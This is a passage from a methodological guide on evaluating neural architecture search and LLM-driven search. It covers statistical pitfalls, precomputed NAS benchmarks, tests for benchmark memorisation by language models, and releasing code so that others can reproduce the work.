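An average over datasets can also hide an inconsistent result. In the re-test of eight NAS methods by Yang and colleagues, ENAS beat random sampling on four of five datasets, by 0.01% to 0.67%, but lost by 3.44% on CIFAR-100. Its average difference was therefore −0.43%, and a table of averages would rank random sampling above ENAS.

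Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks for whether an average difference between two methods is real. The method with the better average should win on more than 60% of datasets. The average gap should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gaps across datasets. Reversing the result should require removing more than 20% of the datasets. When random sampling is compared with ENAS, it passes the second check because its average gap is about 0.25 times the standard deviation. It fails the other two because it wins on only one of five datasets and removing CIFAR-100 alone reverses the result.

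Oh applied the checks to the top models on ten public benchmarks, and more than half of the pairwise comparisons failed at least one. The checks are easy to adopt because they need no new experiments. But they don't use repeated runs, so a comparison can pass all three and still depend on a lucky seed.

### The inflation from reporting the best run

Some papers report the best of several runs instead of the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best run is expected to be better than the average by 1.03 standard deviations for four runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. In Li and Talwalkar's random search with early stopping, the ten final trainings had an average error of 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the expected best was about 3.03 − 1.54 × 0.13 = 2.83%. The actual best was 2.85%.

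Comparing a new method's best of ten runs with a single run of the baseline gives the new method an average advantage of about 1.54 standard deviations, even if the two are equally good. Comparing the best of ten for both is better but still favours the method whose results vary more. If two methods both have an average error of 3.00%, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15 percentage points, their best runs will be around 2.92% and 2.77%.

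Public leaderboards have the same problem, because the top entry is the best of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the SWE-bench Verified scores of 173 language-model systems on 500 software tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the systems again on that sample, and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled the average down to match the full set of 500.

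Two systems tied for first at 79.2%, a score estimated to be inflated by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The data couldn't separate the 13 systems in the leading group. To check the correction on 14 benchmarks, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked the systems on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

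### Choose on validation data, measure on test data

Picking the best candidate is often the whole purpose of a search, and there's nothing wrong with it. The mistake is to report the score that decided the choice. The highest score usually owes something to luck, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. If the candidates' true qualities have variance $s^2$ and the luck has variance $e^2$, the share of the winner's lead that survives a new measurement is on average

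$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Among the 214 random DARTS architectures that Yang and colleagues trained, about a quarter of the variance in accuracy came from the seed. The best architecture reached 97.56%, 0.53 points above the average. If retrained, it should keep about 0.39 points of that lead, for an accuracy of about 97.42%.

Researchers should use the validation data to make every choice, including which architecture to pick, which hyperparameters to use and when to stop. The test score is then unbiased, because luck on the test images had no influence on those choices. Once researchers use a test score to pick between two versions, the test set becomes a second validation set, and its scores are biased upward from then on.

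The damage is greatest when a program reuses a small set many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the program never used.

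The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by one to five points with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't lead to better final instructions. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 untouched questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points, so 64 questions are too few to measure a small gain.

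Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem in a search for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that makes several calls to a language model to solve one problem, for example by asking for a solution and then a critique. They compared three ways of designing scaffolds for the AIME, a school mathematics competition: ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling. Each search scored its candidates three times on each of the 30 questions from 2024 and returned the best. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

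All three searches lost more than ten points of accuracy between validation and test. They also did worse on the test than a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over five or ten attempts at the same question. The majority vote lost only about five points, so harder questions in 2025 explain some of the searches' drop but probably not all of it.

Noise can account for much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy falls to 0.5 points only after more than 60 evaluations of each question. With three evaluations, it would be about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it was. When they scored the chosen scaffolds ten times, the validation accuracies fell and the probability that ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling was 0.49, so the two were indistinguishable.

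Evaluating every candidate 60 times would take more than 20 times the original computation. Gideoni and colleagues suggest an evaluation cascade, which scores all candidates using little computation and then re-scores the best 20% with more repetitions. They estimate that this takes half the computation of using the larger validation set throughout. To pick the winner, they calculate the probability that a single run of one scaffold beats a single run of every other. With these changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better on the test than all the earlier ones, but only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

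### Significance tests or effect sizes

Statisticians disagree about how much weight a p-value should have. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends reporting the estimated difference first, in natural units and as a percentage, then its confidence interval and the conditions under which it holds, and finally the p-value as support. Its reason is that a p-value combines the size of an effect with the number of runs. For example, a gain of 0.02 ± 0.01 points is significant but probably useless, while a gain of 0.3 ± 0.35 points is not significant but is well worth more runs.

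The argument for tests is that they force a decision. A researcher who is free to describe any interval in words can call almost every result promising. A threshold limits this, but only if the researcher really did fix it in advance. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* notes that the conventional 5% level can be too lenient when researchers have many choices about how to evaluate.

Confidence intervals and significance tests need the same runs in practice, and a 95% interval that excludes zero usually corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The conference checklist in *STRABLE* accepts error bars, confidence intervals or tests, provided the authors state which sources of variation these cover. An interval for the difference is the better default because it shows both the size and the uncertainty. Two separate error bars are a poor substitute because they ignore the pairing. A test is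 worth adding when the paper claims that one method beats another, and the researchers should decide beforehand the smallest gain that would matter.

### Models too large to train repeatedly

Training a large language model 29 times to compare two training methods is impractical. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't apply to models that researchers can't retrain, since the test data is then the only source of variation left. What researchers can still do depends on whether the claim is about a particular trained model or the method that produced it.

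For a claim about particular models, resampling the test questions is enough, as in the study of SWE-bench Verified, but the number of questions still matters. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions and 55.6% when the test had 500.

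If the models run as agents, repeating each task is often practical even when retraining is not. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of the software around AI agents that do machine-learning work, calculates the difference between two versions on each task, averages over tasks, and resamples the runs within each task to get a 95% interval. Pairing by task in this way makes the interval narrower. Because the tasks stay fixed, the interval doesn't cover how the versions would compare on other tasks.

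Verma argues that one run can sometimes be enough if measurements within it show that the result is stable. In Verma's example, the result of a technique for generating text faster varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 points between settings. That reasoning works for measuring a finished system, but a single training run can't show how much the next one would differ. Verma had also concluded from one seed that training with weights compressed to four bits did not harm quality, but withdrew that conclusion after working out how many runs the claim needed.

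A laboratory that trains one large model with a new optimiser and one with the old can show which model is better, but not that the optimiser is the reason. To show that, it needs repeated runs with models small enough to train several times, and some evidence that the advantage doesn't shrink as models grow.

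## Use precomputed benchmarks and know their limits

Most researchers cannot run each method 29 times when one complete NAS run takes several GPU days. A tabular benchmark makes this feasible because its creators have already trained every architecture in the search space and published the results. Lindauer and Hutter's *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* recommends doing the many repeats and ablations on such benchmarks and adding a few small experiments with real training.

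### How a lookup replaces training

The builders of a tabular benchmark pick a search space small enough that they can train every architecture in it. They use one fixed training recipe, usually with several seeds, and store the accuracies and training times. A search method then runs as usual, except that a program looks up each score the method needs and adds the stored training time to a simulated clock.

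Suppose a search looks up three architectures with validation accuracies of 93.1%, 92.4% and 93.6% and stored training times of 30, 45 and 20 minutes. The simulated clock then reads 95 minutes, although the lookups took a fraction of a second. The third architecture is the best so far, and the search continues until the clock reaches the time budget.

Each lookup during the search should return the result of one stored seed, chosen at random, to simulate the randomness of a single training run. If a program returns the average of three runs but counts the training time of only one, the search gets a less noisy result than it could have obtained in that time. The final score should be the average of the three test accuracies.

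NAS-Bench-101, from 2019, was the first tabular NAS benchmark. According to *NAS-Bench-Suite* (Mehta, White and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark's cell has up to five operations of three kinds, which gives 423,624 different architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10 with three seeds. The table holds accuracies after 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, so it also suits early-stopping methods such as ASHA.

NAS-Bench-201, from 2020, has a smaller space. Its cell has four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection takes one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. That gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations but only 6,466 distinct networks, because different combinations can produce the same network when some connections are empty or just copy their input. Anyone running random search on this benchmark should report whether they sample from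 the combinations or the distinct networks, since sampling combinations favours networks that appear many times. The benchmark covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels, and it stores results for all 200 epochs.

The number of epochs roughly indicates how much compute it took to build these benchmarks. The totals below count three runs per architecture for the two tabular benchmarks and one for NAS-Bench-301, a surrogate benchmark.

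| Benchmark | Size of the space | Architectures trained | Epochs per run | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 423,624 | all | 108 | 137 million |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 (6,466 distinct) | all, on three datasets | 200 | 28 million, or 12 million without duplicates |
| NAS-Bench-301 | about 10^18 | about 60,000 | 100 | 6 million |

If we assume that an epoch takes ten seconds for a small network on one GPU, the training for NAS-Bench-101 would have taken more than 40 GPU years. That training happened once, and other researchers can use the table without repeating it.

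### Surrogate benchmarks

The DARTS space has 10^18 architectures, too many to train. NAS-Bench-301 contains training results for about 60,000 of them, and a surrogate model fitted to those results predicts the score of any other. The benchmark includes two kinds of surrogate, one made of decision trees (XGBoost) and one a neural network that takes the architecture as a graph. Other surrogate benchmarks use less data. NAS-Bench-MR, for example, covers 10^23 architectures, with 2,500 trained ones for each of its nine settings.

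The first check on a predictor is to compare its predictions with the real scores of architectures that were not used to fit it. The correlation is hard to judge on its own because the real scores are noisy. In the data of Yang and colleagues from the DARTS space, the seed accounted for about a quarter of the variance in a single score. If each architecture were trained twice, the two sets of scores would then have a correlation of about 0.75, and even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only √0.75, or about 0.87, with the scores from a single training. So a predictor that reaches 0.8 against single-training scores is a better guide to an architecture's true quality than one real training is. The seed's share of the variance depends on the training recipe, so benchmark builders should measure it by training some architectures several times.

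A good overall correlation isn't enough, however. It can come mostly from separating poor architectures from decent ones, while a search concentrates on the best ones, so the builders should also compute the correlation within the top few percent. A search also tends to find architectures that the predictor overrates, because it selects for the highest predicted score. To test for this, the builders can leave out all the architectures that one kind of search found, refit the model and check how well it predicts them. Decision trees also predict poorly outside the range of scores in their data, so they may miss an architecture better than any of the 60,000.

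Users can check their results by running the comparison with both predictors and actually training the winning architectures. They should also report the benchmark's version number. Lindauer and Hutter ask benchmark builders to number the versions and release the training data, because a new predictor can change every score.

### An experiment that becomes affordable

Suppose that a researcher wants to compare random search with regularised evolution on NAS-Bench-101. Regularised evolution takes a random sample of the architectures evaluated most recently, changes one operation or connection in the best of them, evaluates the result and repeats. The experiment could go like this:

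1. Fix the settings of both methods, and don't tune them on this table.
2. Run each method 400 times with different seeds, for 200 evaluations each.
3. After every evaluation, record the simulated time and the architecture with the best validation accuracy so far.
4. Plot that architecture's average test accuracy against simulated time, with the quartiles of the 400 runs around the median.
5. At each budget of interest, count how often one method beats the other.

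The 800 searches make 160,000 lookups. Each evaluation would take 18 minutes with real training at ten seconds an epoch, and the whole experiment would take about 5.5 GPU years. Eight such experiments with real training would use as much computation as building the table did. Mehta and colleagues report that a search on the benchmarks in their collection takes at most five minutes on an ordinary processor, so the 800 searches would take at most 67 hours, or one night on eight cores. An ablation of four on/off components, with 400 runs of each of the 16 combinations, would take at most 533 processor hours.

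More runs also let an experiment detect smaller differences. If the final accuracy varies by 0.3 points between runs (an invented figure), five runs per method can reliably detect a difference of about 0.53 points, and 400 runs can detect a difference of about 0.06. With 400 runs, the difference between almost any two methods will be statistically significant, even if it is too small to matter.

The 400 repeats are also not fully independent, because they all draw on the same three trainings of each architecture. If a mediocre architecture had lucky runs when the builders trained it, it will look good in every repeat. The experiment therefore measures the variation between searches very precisely, but not how much the result would change if someone rebuilt the table or used another dataset.

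### Methods that still have to train

A tabular benchmark speeds up the search only for methods that learn from the scores of separately trained architectures. DARTS and other weight-sharing methods learn from their own shared weights, so their search still has to run in full on a GPU. Lindauer and Hutter therefore don't expect many repeated runs of these methods, even on tabular benchmarks. Researchers can still look up the accuracy of the chosen architecture, and of each earlier choice during the search, in the table.

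Some tables don't suit weight-sharing methods. The whole NAS-Bench-101 space can't be represented as one shared network because the number of nodes varies, so a follow-up, NAS-Bench-1Shot1, defines three subsets that can be. Mehta and colleagues could run three weight-sharing methods on only nine benchmarks, with five seeds each. DrNAS did best on five benchmarks and GDAS on four, while DARTS did worse than both.

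The lookups still exposed a serious failure in DARTS. The architectures it finds in its own search space reach about 97% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. On NAS-Bench-201, its architectures reach 54.30%, compared with 93.89% for random search, according to results that *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected from earlier work. The original benchmark hid this weakness because nearly every architecture in it is good.

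### Small spaces and narrow scores

NAS-Bench-201 is small enough that methods can run out of room to improve. A search of 200 evaluations covers about 3% of its distinct networks. AG-Net and DiNAS both reach exactly 94.37% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.51% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that they found the same architectures and that few or none in the benchmark are better. Random search is 0.48 points behind on CIFAR-10. Once methods reach this ceiling, the only useful comparison is how quickly they got there.

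The spread of scores differs a lot between benchmarks. Mehta and colleagues found that the DARTS space has one of the highest median accuracies and one of the smallest spreads. Finding an architecture within 0.1% of the best is therefore more impressive on NAS-Bench-201 with ImageNet16-120 than in the DARTS space. They also found that neighbouring architectures, which differ by a single operation or connection, have the most similar accuracies on NAS-Bench-201 with ImageNet16-120 and the least similar on NAS-Bench-101. This similarity affects methods that move in small steps, such as evolution, but not random search.

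Prior knowledge of the search space can also inflate a method's results. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (Lopes, 2023) found that a few of the available operations are enough to come close to the best accuracy on NAS-Bench-101, NAS-Bench-201 and TransNAS-Bench-101. A method that favours those operations will score well without having learned anything from its evaluations. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), the paper that introduced that benchmark, asks users not to build in a preference for particular operations, since anyone can look up the best architecture. It gives the example that the best CIFAR-10 architecture of a given size is a ResNet.

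### Rankings on two tables and on 25 settings

Mehta and colleagues tested how far conclusions from the popular tables carry over by running five search methods on 25 combinations of search space and dataset, including speech recognition, language modelling and labelling the pixels of an image. Each method had 200 evaluations. The methods were random search, regularised evolution, local search, BANANAS and NPENAS. Local search evaluates all the neighbours of the best architecture so far, while BANANAS and NPENAS use a model to choose candidates. The table gives each method's average rank among the five, where 1 is best.

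| Method | All settings | All settings, tuned on each | NAS-Bench-101 and 201 | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised evolution | 2.36 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| Local search | 2.66 | 2.41 | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| BANANAS | 3.02 | 3.17 | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Random search | 3.47 | 3.97 | 4.50 | 3.06 |
| NPENAS | 3.48 | 3.49 | 2.50 | 3.87 |

Regularised evolution had the best average rank but lost to random search in three settings. A researcher who had used only the two popular benchmarks would have recommended local search, which ranked slightly behind random search on the other benchmarks. NPENAS fell from second on the popular benchmarks to last on the others. The averages count each search space once, so the column for the two popular benchmarks covers only two spaces, and a rank of 1.50 there is weak evidence. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between methods were.

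The rankings of the models that predict an architecture's accuracy changed even more. NAO had the best average rank of the five on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 (1.17) but tied for last on the other benchmarks (4.08). Random forests were best overall with default settings, and XGBoost was best when tuned on each benchmark.

Tuned settings also often failed to carry over. Mehta and colleagues tried 300 random configurations of each method on each benchmark. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much worse the best settings from one space did on another than that space's own best settings. Search methods tuned on NAS-Bench-201 lost 0.25 on NAS-Bench-101, 0.33 on the DARTS space, 0.75 on speech recognition and 0.83 on NAS-Bench-MR. They lost 0.22 on average even between datasets within NAS-Bench-201. Settings from NAS-Bench-101 did better, losing at most 0.27 on five other spaces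 but 0.75 on NAS-Bench-MR. Many of the values are multiples of 0.25, so the measure is coarse, but the losses are large.

Tuning on a table takes almost no compute, so researchers may tune and test a method on the same one. The reported result then measures how well the method fits that table. A better design is to tune on several benchmarks and report results on others not used for tuning.

### Datasets that the methods had never seen

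Nearly all these tables include CIFAR-10. When Lindauer and Hutter wrote their advice, more than 300 NAS papers had followed Zoph and Le, and CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank still dominated the experiments. Developers keep the ideas that work on those two datasets, so the field can overfit them even if no single paper tunes on test data. Lopes found that searching directly on ImageNet16-120 or TransNAS-Bench-101 gives more reliable comparisons than searching only on CIFAR-10.

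*Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (Geada, Towers and colleagues, 2024) presents eight new datasets made for a series of NAS competitions. Entrants developed their methods on a few sample datasets, and the organisers then ran the methods on others that nobody else had seen. Some of the tasks are easy for people, such as AddNIST, where the network has to add three handwritten digits held in an image's three colour channels. Others look like noise, such as Language, where four six-letter words are encoded as a grid of dots and the network has to identify which of ten languages they come from.

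Geada and colleagues also ran existing methods and reported test accuracies for two descendants of DARTS, random search in the same space, and the best of seven hand-designed networks.

| Dataset | PC-DARTS | DrNAS | Random search | Best hand-designed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | 96.60% | 97.06% | 97.07% | 94.87% |
| Language | 90.12% | 88.55% | 90.12% | 93.97% |
| MultNIST | 96.68% | 98.10% | 96.55% | 94.01% |
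| CIFARTile | 92.28% | 81.08% | 90.74% | 51.28% |
| Gutenberg | 49.12% | 46.62% | 47.72% | 45.53% |
| Isabella | 65.77% | 64.53% | 66.35% | 63.27% |
| GeoClassing | 94.61% | 96.03% | 95.54% | 94.21% |
| Chesseract | 57.20% | 58.24% | 59.16% | 59.60% |

Random search beat both PC-DARTS and DrNAS on AddNIST, Isabella and Chesseract and tied with PC-DARTS on Language. Averaged over the eight datasets, it scored 80.4%, against 80.3% for PC-DARTS and 78.8% for DrNAS. The paper gives no spread across runs, and the win on AddNIST is a difference of one test image in 10,000, so the results on individual datasets are weak evidence. But neither method shows a consistent advantage over random search, and the 2019 re-tests of similar methods on familiar data found much the same.

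The comparison with hand-designed networks is less convincing. All seven trained for 64 epochs at the same learning rate, with no tuning, and ConvNeXt scored only 38% on AddNIST, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly. The summary of the best result on each dataset also leaves out random search. On Chesseract, where the task is to predict who won a chess game, random search in a different search space scored 68.83%, compared with 62.98% for the best competition entry.

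Geada and colleagues note that their datasets stop being unseen once people use them. By 2026, Jeong and colleagues had included CIFARTile, one of those datasets, in their tests of AgentNAS, so researchers have to keep testing on new data.

### Language models and the tables, 2025 and 2026

Recent searches that use language models still rely heavily on NAS-Bench-201. For example, *CoLLM-NAS* (2025), in which two language models cooperate on a search, compares its system with a single-model version over ten runs and also varies the prompts, the underlying models and the amount of memory each model keeps. Few groups would have enough compute to run this many checks if they had to train the networks instead of looking up results in the table.

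Other researchers use the tables as training data. For *LM-Searcher*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 228,000 examples drawn from NAS benchmarks. Each architecture appears as a string of digits, such as 333123, and the model learns to pick the most promising one from a list after seeing the scores of others. On NAS-Bench-201, its choices averaged 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 72.96% on CIFAR-100 and 46.51% on ImageNet16-120 over five runs, which is 0.3 to 0.9 points above random search.

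The 2025 paper lists NAS-Bench-101 as a source of training data and also reports scores on it, so those scores aren't an independent test. The group's 2026 paper lists NAS-Bench-301 as a source instead. Neither paper lists NAS-Bench-201, so results on it are a more independent test, although it shares CIFAR-10 with both source benchmarks.

The main results table in the 2025 paper also mixes benchmark scores with results that aren't comparable. Its CIFAR-10 column lists an error of 2.76% for DARTS and 5.63% for AG-Net. The DARTS figure comes from the DARTS search space, with large networks and long training, while the AG-Net figure comes from NAS-Bench-201, where 5.63% is the best error reported in these comparisons. On NAS-Bench-201, AG-Net's error is 40 percentage points lower than that of DARTS, but the table makes it look twice as high.

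A third group of studies uses only a benchmark's rules. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a search that follows the training recipe and size limits of NAS-Bench-201 but may build networks outside that benchmark's search space. The table can't score such networks, so the developers trained the candidates themselves. They report results after 100 and 500 architectures, with error bars from three runs. A score above the table's maximum would show that the wider space contains better networks, not that the search method is better. The search starts from ResNet-32, which is already strong on these datasets, so every baseline should start there too.

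### Whether the models have memorised the answers

NAS-Bench-201 has been public since 2020, and language models train on much of the public internet. A model that has memorized the table, or papers that describe its best architectures, could propose those architectures without searching. No published test seems to check directly whether a language model has memorized a NAS table.

The closest evidence comes from *SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025), whose updated version includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meindl and colleagues scored optimisers on nine groups of problems, with 0 for the median random choice and 1 for the best possible. After 25 evaluations on NAS-Bench-201, GPT-5.4 scored 0.999, while three versions of HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimiser, scored 0.80 to 0.86. On an aerofoil design problem that Meindl and colleagues built themselves, GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and the best version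 of HEBO scored 0.74. They suggest that GPT-5.4 may have memorised some of the public benchmarks, and they traced its advantage on those benchmarks to its first five proposals.

General knowledge about neural networks, as well as memory, could explain the result. A model can learn from its training data that 3×3 convolutions and skip connections work well, and favouring them gets a search close to the best result on NAS-Bench-201. Qwen 3.5, a much smaller model, also did well there, scoring 0.956. GPT-5.4 also beat HEBO on mixing paints, a problem whose data was not online. Using general knowledge is legitimate because it would also help on a new dataset, unlike a memorised table.

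An ablation in *LM-Searcher* provides some evidence against memorisation, at least for that model. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the scores in the prompt so that they no longer matched the architectures, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.20% to 93.87%, about the level of random search. A model that had memorised the table could have ignored the false scores. But the digit strings may have kept the model from recognising the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about models that see the operations' names.

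Researchers in neighbouring fields have built more direct tests of whether language models have memorised a benchmark. In *HapBO*, Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) asked models to guess the best settings in published tables of hyperparameter results without seeing any scores. The guesses achieved 48% to 68% of the possible improvement, and no model recalled an optimum. The models gave the exact optimum of standard mathematical test functions when told their names, which shows that the test can detect recall. Giroux and colleagues then built a new benchmark that no model could have seen, and their method had the best result there too. *DASH* (2026) similarly audited tables of chemical reactions by checking whether a model could reproduce them and by having it rank 40 candidates before it had seen any results. Neither check found evidence of memorisation.

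The same approach would work for NAS, in four steps:

1. Give the model the benchmark's name and some architectures, and ask for their accuracies. Compare the errors with those of a simple formula based on the number of convolutions, since a good guess isn't proof of recall.
2. Ask for the best 25 architectures without showing any scores, and compare them with 25 random ones and with 25 that follow a common rule of thumb.
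3. Repeat the search with neutral labels for the operations and no dataset name. If the advantage disappears, it came from knowledge or memory of the benchmark and not from reasoning about the scores.
4. Build a small new table on a dataset published after the model's training data ends, and repeat the comparison there.

The last step is the most informative because it is the only one in which the researchers can rule out memory. A cell with four connections and four possible operations for each has 256 combinations. Training each combination with three seeds, at half an hour per run, takes 16 GPU days, which is less compute than two of Li and Talwalkar's reruns of DARTS.

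## Release and report what a stranger needs to rerun the work

Researchers can build on NAS-Bench-101 because its creators published the results and the training settings. Most NAS papers of the time came with much less. In their audit of 12 NAS papers from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019, Li and Talwalkar looked for four things:

| Material | What a stranger can do with it | Result of the audit |
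|---|---|---|
| Search code | Run the search and get an architecture | 6 of 12 papers |
| Evaluation code | Train that architecture and get the reported score | 7 of 12 papers |
| Record of tuning | Repeat any tuning of the final network | Missing for ENAS and DARTS |
| Random seeds | Check that the search really returns the published architecture | 0 of 12 papers |

Five of the 12 teams released no code. Of the seven that released evaluation code, one documented its tuning, and Li and Talwalkar knew of no tuning by four others.

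None of the 12 papers came with its seeds, so none was exactly reproducible. Anyone can train a published architecture and check its score, but only a rerun with the same seeds can confirm that the search found it. Four papers came with the other three items, which are enough to test broad reproducibility.

### What to release

Lindauer and Hutter open their advice on code in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* with a remark from 1995 by Buckheit and Donoho, who called an article about computational science mere advertising for the scholarship. The scholarship itself, they wrote, is the complete software environment and the instructions that produced the figures. For a NAS paper, that means releasing:

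1. The training code, which produces the reported score from an architecture. On CIFAR-10 this is usually a single file that uses only open-source libraries. If a larger experiment depends on an in-house framework, the main source code is still worth releasing.
2. The search code, including the step that chooses among the winners of several searches.
3. The search space, as code. Li and Talwalkar used the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, but their random search could return cells containing the "zero" operation, which DARTS drops from its final cells. They suspected that this had held back their results. Two papers can name the same space and still search different ones.
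4. Every hyperparameter of the final training and of the search method, with an account of how the researchers chose them.
5. The seeds for the search, the choice among winners and the final training. Lindauer and Hutter suggest a plain sequence such as 1 to 10, which also makes it harder to pick lucky seeds.
6. The exact version of every library, in a file that an installer can read.
7. The type and number of GPUs and the running time.
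8. A container, which packs the code and its libraries into one file that runs on other machines.
9. The log and scores of every run, including those that the paper leaves out.

The first five items closely match the five boxes on code in Lindauer and Hutter's checklist. Lindauer and Hutter point out that using an existing NAS benchmark unchanged is the easiest way to tick the first three boxes.

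Researchers often leave out the file that lists library versions, although it takes minutes to write. The NeurIPS organisers explicitly recommend including one, but *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found such files no more often in code from NeurIPS papers than in code from ICML or ICLR papers.

### Making code give the same result twice

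Seeds are useless if the code gives different results with the same seed, as the DARTS code for CIFAR-10 did. Li and Talwalkar traced this to the way the program loaded its data and to cuDNN, Nvidia's library of GPU routines for neural networks. They fixed it with a few changes:

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Set `cudnn.benchmark` to false | Otherwise the library times several routines and picks the fastest, which can differ between runs |
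| Set `cudnn.deterministic` to true | The library then uses only routines that give the same result each time |
| Seed Python's `random` package as well as NumPy and PyTorch | Each of the three has its own random number generator |
| Load the data without multiple threads | Otherwise the random image distortions can depend on which thread runs first |

They left cuDNN itself on, because turning it off would have slowed training more. Loading data in a single thread can also slow training when the images need a lot of preparation. A researcher who doesn't want to slow down every run could use the slower settings only for the runs behind the main claims.

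The simplest test is to run the program twice with the same seed and compare the training error at every step. The first step where the runs differ shows where to look for the cause. Interrupting and resuming one of the runs, as Bouthillier and colleagues did, makes the test stricter.

Some randomness remains even after these changes. Li and Talwalkar's results for ASHA, the early-stopping random search, aren't exactly reproducible, partly because ASHA's decisions depend on the order in which parallel jobs finish. Suppose architectures A, B, C and D finish their first epoch with accuracies of 51%, 52%, 50% and 49%. ASHA promotes the top quarter, so B moves up. If a fifth architecture, E, finishes before D with 54%, then E moves up and B waits. This can happen with the same seeds if the GPUs run at slightly different speeds. Researchers can log the order in which jobs finish so that others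 can replay the same decisions.

If a search calls a commercial language model, the provider may later update or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the calls. The release should therefore include the model's exact version, every prompt and every program the model returned. With those programs, a stranger can at least run the scoring again.

### Release the code before cleaning it

Lindauer and Hutter advise researchers to put their code online exactly as they used it, labelled as a research prototype. In their experience, researchers who promise to release code after cleaning it usually don't release it at all, though they intend to. A cleaned version can follow later.

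Publishing the original, messy code also has scientific value because that code produced the published numbers. Cleaning changes the code, and a cleaned version that nobody has rerun may no longer produce them.

Untidy code is worth releasing, because readers can only find out whether it is correct by looking at it. Researchers usually object that such code is embarrassing and hard to use. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) reject a lack of time for polishing as an excuse, arguing that disorganised software probably means unreliable results. That seems too harsh, because plenty of ugly code is correct.

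Code can also contain mistakes, and anyone who reruns it will reproduce them. Someone who writes a new program from the paper's description tests the idea more independently. Edward Raff tried this with 255 papers, without consulting the original code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the difference suggests that papers leave out much of what a stranger needs.

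### Code that stops working

Released code can stop working within a few years even if nobody changes it. In *Long-term Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Towers, Forshaw and colleagues (2022) tried to run several common NAS methods and had significant problems with three quarters of them.

DARTS was one of the easiest to rerun. Its instructions call for version 0.3.1 of PyTorch, the deep learning library, which by 2022 was available only for Apple computers, so Towers and colleagues had to rewrite parts of the code for a newer version. ENAS was harder. Its instructions omitted the list of libraries for the image experiments, which turned up in an answer to a user's question. Users had posted fixes for several bugs, but nobody had added them to the main code. Users also had to install one of the required Nvidia libraries by hand, from an archive that needs an account.

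Towers and colleagues concluded that existing checklists cover only the moment of publication. They wrote a checklist of 17 criteria for the longer term and applied it to ENAS, DARTS and two descendants of DARTS, PC-DARTS and DrNAS. All four had public source code and examples of the main commands. None had a container, a file for building one, accessible pseudocode (a plain outline of the algorithm), or complete instructions for searching, training and testing from scratch.

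The container is the most useful of these criteria because a saved image includes the libraries and keeps working after they disappear from the internet. A build file is much smaller, but it downloads the libraries for each build, so it fails once one of them is gone. It makes sense to release both. An image can still stop working because old GPU libraries may not support new GPUs, and pseudocode is then the last resort.

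Rewriting old code for new libraries slightly changes the experiment, so a worse score could come from the method or from the rewriting. Anyone who updates an old baseline should first check that it still reaches its published result.

### What checklists and code policies have changed

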